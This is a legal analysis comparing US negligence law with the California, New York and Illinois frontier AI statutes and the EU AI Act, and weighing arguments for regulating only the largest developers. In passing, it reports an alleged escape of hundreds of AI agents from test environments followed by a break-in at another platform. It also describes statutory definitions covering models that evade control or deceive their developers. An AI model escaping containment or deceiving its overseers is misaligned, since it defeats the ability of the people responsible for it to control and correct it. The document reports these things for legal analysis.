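# Frontier AI statutes for the largest developers and negligence law for everyone

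## What does negligence law require, and of whom?

Two bodies of American law apply to a company that trains an AI model and lets other people use it. The older one is negligence, the tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) under which people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges built most of it case by case, and it covers drivers, landlords, surgeons and toy makers. The newer one is the frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois, whose main duties fall on large frontier developers. A large frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and together with its affiliates it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every other developer is called a smaller developer here, even a rich firm whose models stay below the compute threshold.

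Most of the statutory duties don't apply to smaller developers. Whether these developers must still pay when their models hurt someone depends first on what negligence law requires, and of whom.

### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove all four elements that the Arizona Supreme Court listed in *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* (2018): the defendant's duty to conform to a certain standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages.

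The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. A judge decides whether the defendant owed this duty and can dismiss the case at the start if not. A defendant breaches the duty if their conduct falls below the standard of care, which is the amount of care the duty requires in the circumstances. Juries usually decide whether a breach occurred. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that courts may adopt or ignore, the jury decides this whenever reasonable minds can differ on it (Steenson 2023).

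To establish causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Under the Restatement's approach, the injury must also be of the general type whose risk made the conduct careless. For example, if a company neglects to test whether its model helps poisoners, a user who loses his savings on the model's stock tips cannot base a negligence claim on that failure.

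Defendants often fight hardest over whether the harm would have happened anyway. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, OpenAI told the court that its chatbot ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). If a jury accepted that he would have died anyway, the claim would fail however careless the company had been.

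The last element, damage, is the simplest. Somebody must have suffered actual harm, so a near miss gives nobody a claim.

### Who owes the duty

California's starting rule is section 1714 of its Civil Code, which dates from 1872 and makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The rule has no revenue or headcount threshold and is not limited to particular industries. It mentions one trade, firearms and ammunition, only to make clear that the trade is not exempt. The California Supreme Court began from this section in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest sued after hurting his hand on a cracked tap in his host's bathroom. The court dropped older rules that gave social guests less protection than business visitors, and held that judges should depart from the general duty only for clear reasons of public policy.

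The Restatement reaches much the same result without a statute. Stapleton (2009) explains that section 7 presumes a duty if the actor's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and section 37 presumes no duty if it does not. She objects that the Restatement never defines creating a risk. That gap matters for software that strangers can misuse. An injured person will argue that the developer created the risk by training and publishing the model. The developer will answer that the user created the risk, and that it merely failed to stop him. The plaintiff's description seems the better one where the model gave the user an ability he would otherwise have lacked, but a court has to choose between the two descriptions without an answer in the Restatement's text.

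Not all states accept section 7. According to the opinion in *Quiroz*, most have used foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, so a defendant owes one if he should realise that his conduct creates an unreasonable risk. The Third Restatement removes foreseeability from the question of duty and leaves it to the jury, which makes it harder for a judge to end a case early. Arizona has also stopped using foreseeability to decide duty, but in *Quiroz* its Supreme Court declined to adopt the Restatement's presumption of duty.

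New York and Illinois, the other two states with frontier AI statutes, each take their own approach to deciding whether a duty exists. New York courts ask whether the defendant owed a duty to the plaintiff's class, and they worry openly about unlimited liability. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot by criminals a duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns, even though the harm was foreseeable. Illinois courts state the duty almost as broadly as California's do, but before imposing it they weigh four factors, which the state's Supreme Court applied in *Simpkins v. CSX Transportation* (2012): how foreseeable the injury was, how likely it was, how heavy the burden of guarding against it would be, and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant.

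For the same model and the same victim, a developer could therefore be presumed to owe a duty in California but have real room to dispute it in New York. None of the three states exempts small developers, though a small defendant could use the last Illinois factor to argue against a duty.

### How much care is enough

The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose from a New York pier and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Its owner wanted compensation from the companies that had set it adrift, and they replied that the owner had been careless too. Hand said that this depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the severity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was at fault if B was less than P times L.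 Keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test as Hand used it differs somewhat from the one that modern writers on law and economics use under his name. The usual modern version counts only the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. If P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, care is lacking when

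B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges mostly tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The formula offers a structured way to answer that question, and it is easiest to follow with numbers.

Take an invented developer, Company S. It has 40 staff, $30 million in revenue, and $25 million in assets and insurance. It trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^25 operations, less than a third of the statutory compute line, and releases it as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Before the release S could run a $400,000 programme of misuse testing and mitigation. It skips the programme. Without it, the chance that somebody uses the model to cause a $200 million injury is 0.8%; with it, the chance would have been 0.3%. The expected saving is

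(0.008 − 0.003) × $200 million = $1 million

The precaution would have cost $400,000 and saved $1 million on average, so S is in breach under the formula. The formula does not include S's revenue or headcount.

If S had run the programme, a 0.3% chance of the injury would have remained, with an expected cost of $600,000. S would not have to pay if that injury happened, unless some further precaution was also worth its price. Strict liability differs from negligence because a defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took care.

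The result also depends on numbers that nobody could measure this precisely. The programme pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of injury by at least 0.2 percentage points. In a real trial, S's experts would say the reduction would have been smaller, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. They might add that mitigation makes a model less useful to honest users, a loss that counts as part of the burden along with the $400,000.

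A developer can also be in breach without being shown to have caused the injury. Suppose the injury has happened. On the figures given, the programme would have prevented five in eight such injuries, or 62.5%, which meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the programme would have cut the chance only to 0.5%, the expected saving would be $600,000 and S would still be in breach, but the programme would have prevented only three in eight injuries, and on those figures alone the victims would lose. Courts generally want evidence about the particular event as well as a ratio, which here means evidence on whether the tests would have revealed the specific capability the attacker used.

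### Liability after harm, regulation before it

If S skips the programme, there is a 99.2% chance that the injury never happens. In that case S has been careless but owes nobody anything, because negligence law requires damage for a claim. If people are hurt, they have to find a lawyer, trace the injury to S's model and prove that S breached its duty of care. A court then decides, perhaps years later, what S should have done. Even if the injured people win, S's $25 million covers only an eighth of the loss.

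A regulatory statute reverses this order. The legislature writes the duties down in advance, and a public enforcer, such as a state attorney general, brings the case. A company that omits a listed step has broken the law even if nobody is harmed, and enforcement does not depend on victims discovering anything. But the statute covers only the companies the legislature chose and requires only the steps it thought of. Because the duty of reasonable care has no fixed list, it extends to precautions nobody had invented when the legislature voted, and S cannot look up in advance exactly what it must do.

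The prospect of a negligence suit can still change behaviour before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for its carelessness has a reason to spend the $400,000. Court rulings also accumulate into rules. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) raised the possibility that judges would set de facto safety standards while federal lawmakers had yet to act.

Private plaintiffs can sometimes seek orders about future conduct as well, though they tend to use law other than negligence. In November 2026 four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which seeks an injunction under California's unfair competition statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Among other episodes, the groups cite the escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents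 from their test environments in July and the break-in at another company's platform that followed. The defendants are all among the industry's largest companies, and none is in S's position.

### What courts have decided about AI developers

As of late 2026, no jury appears to have found an AI developer negligent, and no appeals court seems to have ruled on whether developers owe a duty of care to people harmed by their models. Trial courts have issued a handful of rulings, and many complaints are pending.

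The most direct ruling on whether a developer took enough care comes from a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist a fabricated allegation about him, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault even by the ordinary negligence standard, and he had no damages to recover.

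The second ground matters most here. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces passages in which the court found no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up, but the court answered that such a rule would amount to strict liability. In Hand's terms, Walters had identified a risk but no precaution. The victims of Company S could make a stronger argument, because the testing programme is a specific precaution with a price. The decision is also only one trial court's view of harm to reputation, and it does not bind courts hearing cases about physical injury.

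In 2025, a federal judge in Florida held that a mother suing Google and the chatbot start-up Character.AI over her son's suicide had adequately alleged that the companies owed a duty of care, because releasing the chatbot created a foreseeable risk that they could control (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury weighed the evidence, because the two companies settled with several families in January 2026 and admitted no liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026).

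Most of the pending cases are against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a group consolidated in a San Francisco court. Of the eight cases in the original motion, five claim wrongful death. Four rely on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach, and all four invoke California's criminal ban on aiding suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Eight state attorneys general announced suits the same day, but they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety rather than of negligence.

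In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but did not decide whether the company had been negligent. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was about overlap with the state cases.

Social media litigation has gone further. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions in damages. In June 2026 the trial judge let the verdict stand, reasoning that the harm came from the platforms' design, not their content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* treats the case as a preview for AI companies but notes that appeal courts have yet to address the hard questions. Meta has said it expects to win on appeal.

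The pending cases over mass shootings are the closest to Company S, because the people hurt were not the chatbot's users. OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November the company asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

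In California lawsuits over a massacre in Canada, OpenAI is resisting a comparison with psychotherapists, who must warn of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A duty to warn fits a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers and can read the conversations. S gave its model away and cannot see what users do with it, so people harmed by the model would have to argue that the release itself was careless.

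## Which developers do the frontier AI statutes bind, and to do what?

Company S could release its open-weight model in California, New York and Illinois without owing any duties under those states' frontier AI statutes, because it used 3×10^25 operations in training and the threshold in all three statutes is 10^26. With four times the compute, it would owe a few duties. If it also had more than $500 million in annual revenue, it would owe many more.

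The statutes are SB 53 in California, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California legislated first and the other two states copied most of its definitions, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template". The statutes differ mostly in their deadlines, penalties and audits.

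### The two coverage tests

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the original training run. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that a model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later. For example, a developer that uses 9×10^25 operations on the original run and 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model.

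In California and New York, anyone who starts a training run intending to use more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even if they never finish or release the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves out the words about intention, so a developer there might argue that the law doesn't apply until the run passes 10^26 operations.

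Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold that makes a frontier developer large. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The revenue need not come from AI, so a lab with $20 million in sales is large if a supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales owns it. Money raised from investors isn't revenue, so a lab that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing isn't large unless a high-revenue investor controls it. The statutes don't specify how big a stake amounts to control, which could matter for labs that have sold large minority stakes to technology companies.

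The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a lab whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 joins the upper tier on 1 January 2027.

New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, along with the Empire AI research consortium. California's legislators expected their definitions to become outdated, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them, though only the legislature can make the change.

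### What every frontier developer must do

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of this information concerns danger, and a developer could provide it all without testing the model for misuse.

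A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A statement made in good faith doesn't break this rule if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Both duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in all three states and quite narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

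- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the trained parameters). It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

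If Company S had used 1.2×10^26 operations and its revenue were still $30 million, it would have to publish the transparency report but could still skip the $400,000 programme of misuse testing. The $200 million injury in the example would probably not count as catastrophic unless it involved death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the injury came from a cyberattack that a human hacker directed with the model's help, it would fall outside the second form however large the damage.

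California and Illinois also prohibit every frontier developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report either a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the statute. New York's act has no such protection.

### What only large frontier developers must do

The main extra duty is to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses to decide that a model could be dangerous, the mitigations it applies, how it reviews them before deployment, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new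 version and its reasons within 30 days.

The statutes leave the content of these commitments largely to the company. They don't set a maximum acceptable risk or prohibit the release of a model that exceeds one. A developer with a demanding framework can break the law by failing to apply a safeguard that a rival never promised. If it finds a promise too expensive, it can change the framework, but it must publish an explanation that customers, journalists and the attorney general can read.

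Large frontier developers must also use their transparency reports to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what other steps the developer took under its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California and Illinois, they must also provide an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns.

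New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a disclosure statement naming its significant owners and contact people, and pays a share of the regulator's costs.

Only Illinois requires independent audits, which must take place every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

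The auditor checks whether the company complied with the framework and transparency requirements, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor doesn't have to certify that a model is safe, so a company could pass with a weak framework that it followed carefully. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

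If Company S crossed both thresholds, it would have to assess its model for catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results. What S had written in its framework would determine whether that assessment included the tests in the $400,000 programme.

### Dates, penalties and enforcers

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
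| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
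| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pays it | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |
| Who brings the case | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Penalty for not filing a disclosure statement | No filing duty | $1,000 a day, imposed by the new office | $1,000 a day, imposed by the agency |

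Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 6 July as the date Illinois' governor signed the statute, while Latham & Watkins gives 7 July, but the difference doesn't matter here. Because the statute's requirements start at different times, a large frontier developer deploying a model in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework from January 2027, although the state doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. Companies that already have one for California can presumably use that.

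The penalty clauses cover fewer developers than the duties do. California's civil penalty applies only to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York and Illinois clauses have the same limit. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but none of the three statutes sets a civil penalty for failing to do so.

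Other law may fill part of this gap. In California, employees can sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them, whatever its revenue. The state's unfair competition law also lets public prosecutors and some private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break another statute, but no court appears to have decided whether this covers a breach of SB 53.

The penalties are small even for large developers. A company just over the revenue threshold risks at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. The total could grow if a court treated a long-running failure as many violations, which the statutes neither require nor rule out.

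### Did New York keep a $100 million compute-cost test?

New York's amended RAISE Act has no cost threshold, though law firms have published conflicting accounts. *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, from A&O Shearman, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, and a large developer as one that has spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from Morrison Foerster, lists the compute threshold without a cost threshold and adds California's revenue threshold.

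The two firms are describing different versions of the law. The bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains both $100 million tests. But Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it in the new year. In January, Loring (2026) warned in *New York's RAISE Act* that the statute "as literally enacted" used compute cost and that a revenue test would replace it.

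The promised amendment is the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Its second section repeals and replaces the entire earlier article, and the new definitions of frontier model and large frontier developer don't mention training cost. Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the final version.

The old test may have been law for about a week. The December act was due to take effect on its ninetieth day, around 19 March, and Hochul did not sign the amendment postponing the whole act to 2027 until eight days later. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce the test during that time.

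Cooley lists an annual independent audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions that the amendment removed, but the repealed version contained neither when it was signed. They may come from an earlier draft.

### How a duty of care dropped out

None of the three enacted statutes creates a general duty of reasonable care. A large frontier developer must disclose, report, tell the truth and follow its own framework. If it does all that but releases a model that a careful company would have held back, it has not broken the statute. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section requires it. All three statutes leave duties under other law in place.

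California nearly enacted such a duty in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and it would have forbidden them to release a model that posed such a risk. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It had no revenue test, but it would not have covered Company S either. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the training compute, or more than $10 million for a model above the $100 million threshold.

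New York got further with the December 2025 version of RAISE, which required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm and banned them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March amendment removed the safeguards duty and the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped the reference to injunctions.

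The main duties also came to bind fewer companies, at least at the lower end. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue line at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million before passing the bill. That moved a frontier developer with $200 million in revenue from the upper tier to the lower one. New York's switch from compute spending to revenue had a similar effect on start-ups. A company with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million on one frontier model would have been a large developer under the December text. Under the amended text, it must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty under the act if it doesn't.

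Morrison Foerster accordingly describes New York's amendment as narrowing the upper tier. That is right for companies with large budgets and little revenue, but the change also brings some models in. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours,

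and costs about $139 million. If the next generation of chips is twice as fast at the same rent, the same run costs about $69 million. Under the December text that second model would not have been a frontier model at all, because it cost less than $100 million. Under the amended text it is one, and a company with $2 billion in revenue that trained it would owe the full set of duties. As computing gets cheaper, the old test would have released more and more models of the same size.

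The amendment also dropped a separate test for models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

### The European Union's two tiers

The EU AI Act also divides developers into two tiers, but it does so without regard to revenue. Its base duties apply to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the main sign that a model is general-purpose is that it can generate language, images or video and its training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold.

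These providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold to the class based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. Providers in this upper tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Fines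 for either tier can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

EU law treats Company S very differently because its training compute is three times the level that triggers the European presumption. If S makes its model available in the EU, it must notify the Commission, and unless it can rebut the presumption, it must also test for misuse and mitigate the risks it finds. The open-source exemption wouldn't remove these duties. The EU requires something close to the programme that S can skip under the three state statutes, although an EU regulator might accept a cheaper version from a company with 40 staff.

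The upper tier of the EU act requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, while the American statutes mainly require a large developer to publish how it handles catastrophic risks and then follow its published approach. Neither the EU act nor the American statutes impose a general duty of reasonable care toward injured people.

### How many developers the statutes cover

In December 2026 there was no official count of the developers these statutes bind. California keeps no register. New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and Illinois must do the same. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of New York's section. Neither list will include frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

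Outsiders have to estimate which developers fall in the upper tier, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies are the obvious candidates. Each had well over $500 million in revenue in 2025, counting affiliates, and has probably trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Microsoft, Amazon and the largest Chinese technology companies easily meet the revenue test, but which of them have passed the compute threshold is harder to tell. The total is plausibly between five and a dozen.

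The American lower tier may be almost empty. It covers companies that earn no more than $500 million a year but have started a training run that could cost about $100 million, which describes a few heavily funded start-ups at most.

Europe's upper tier is larger. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers. The number has almost certainly risen since.

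## What reasons are given for regulating only the largest developers?

Legislators in the three states put the full set of duties on perhaps five to a dozen companies. California's legislators gave their reason in finding (k) of SB 53 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*). They wanted a law that would track the frontier of AI research and alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

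SB 53's compute test is meant to identify models that might be dangerous, while its revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply. The statute does not treat revenue as evidence of danger. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, it must aim for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" companies.

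Before the committee hearing of July 2025, the bill's only threshold was 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. In a later analysis, the committee attributed the increase to $500 million to opponents' concerns.

A good reason for the statute's test of possible danger may not justify its revenue test, and vice versa. If a start-up with little revenue trains a frontier model, the model meets the test for possible danger, and only the revenue test exempts the company from assessing the risk.

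### New capabilities appear first in the largest models

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that new and dangerous capabilities will probably emerge first at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them. Watching the frontier also shows the government what a much wider range of people will soon be able to do. Toner and Fist gave a technical basis for this view after a series of workshops in 2023. Among models of the same type, more training compute tends to mean more capability, so the first model with a new capability is likely to be one trained with an enormous amount of compute.

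This is a reason for the compute test only, because a model's abilities don't depend on what its developer sold last year.

The fact that dangers appear first at the frontier is a good reason to start regulating there, but a weak reason to regulate only there, because the dangers spread to smaller developers. Ball himself expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as algorithms improve and computing costs fall. If training costs fell at that rate, an ability that took a $100 million training run in 2026 would take a $10 million run in 2027 and a $1 million run in 2028. By then a company with 40 staff could release a model with the same ability. The statutes would have given everyone useful early warning, but they would put no duty on that company. California's legislators seem to have accepted this, writing in finding (n) that models from smaller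 companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier". It can refer to models at the current cutting edge, a group that changes every year, or to models above a fixed level of risk. If California raised its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations to keep up with the cutting edge, developers of models between the two thresholds would lose their duties even though those models were as capable as before. If the threshold stays at 10^26, it will cover more and more models that are no longer cutting-edge. Toner and Fist prefer the moving definition because they mainly want governments to learn what is coming. The fixed definition makes more sense if the main goal is to prevent harm.

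### Safety depends on the whole company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for targeting regulation at large companies. They argue that the law should cover a developer based on what kind of company it is, rather than on the properties of one of its models or how customers use that model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and performs better with more computing power for that reasoning. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They think California's vetoed SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

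Training compute is also hard to define. A legislature has to decide whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted. If a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, someone has to decide whether the law covers the second model too. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

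If a legislature avoided proxies and regulated any model with a dangerous capability, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for the capability. A problem with rules about uses is that users can't detect or fix a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. Such rules can also apply to a great many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

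Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers partly because some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might also own a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does, and the two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different, because a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a drug that has already shipped more dangerous.

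They therefore propose a trigger based on spending. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they would consider other triggers, including spending on compute alone. They expect company characteristics to change more slowly than models do, so legislators would need to update the law less often. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

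The three state statutes follow part of this plan, because a framework must cover several subjects, such as internal governance, that concern the whole company. But the framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. The July version of SB 53 applied to foundation models generally, and the committee's September analysis lists excluding models below the compute threshold as one of the changes that narrowed the bill. A small model from a large developer can therefore fall outside the framework, which is the problem o1-mini was supposed to illustrate.

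Revenue and research spending also select different companies. An independent lab that spends $1.5 billion of investors' money a year but has sold nothing would meet the $1 billion research spending trigger but not the revenue test. A lab that spends $200 million a year and belongs to a supermarket chain would meet only the revenue test. Spending on AI research seems the better sign that a company is working at the frontier.

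The argument from company-wide risks justifies exempting small companies less than it first appears to. A lab with 40 staff can also hire a saboteur or lose an algorithm, and it probably has fewer people guarding against either. The argument shows how far the duties should reach once a company is covered. To justify a size limit, Ball and Ramakrishnan also need to assume that failures spread further at companies whose systems have hundreds of millions of users, and that regulators have limited attention.

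They also concede that their approach may cover too little. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating a few large companies would not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer to that. They suggest investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure. They also mention strict limits on possessing powerful models, but they doubt such limits would work for long without international coordination and worry about the harm to personal liberty.

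### Regulators have little expertise to spread

Ball argues that focusing on a few companies lets the state act without a massive expansion. Toner and Fist reported that government agencies lacked capacity on AI in general and on frontier AI in particular. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A state office with a handful of specialists could read ten companies' safety frameworks closely, but it would have to skim 200.

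This is a reason to keep the number of covered companies low, whichever test is used. In practice, the compute test accounts for nearly all of the exclusions. Few companies are above the compute threshold and below the revenue threshold, so moving them into the upper tier would add only a few sets of documents. Even the European threshold of 10^25 operations had covered only about a dozen developers by mid-2025. But the number will grow as computing gets cheaper, and Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably worry that a fixed threshold would eventually draw attention away from the most advanced systems.

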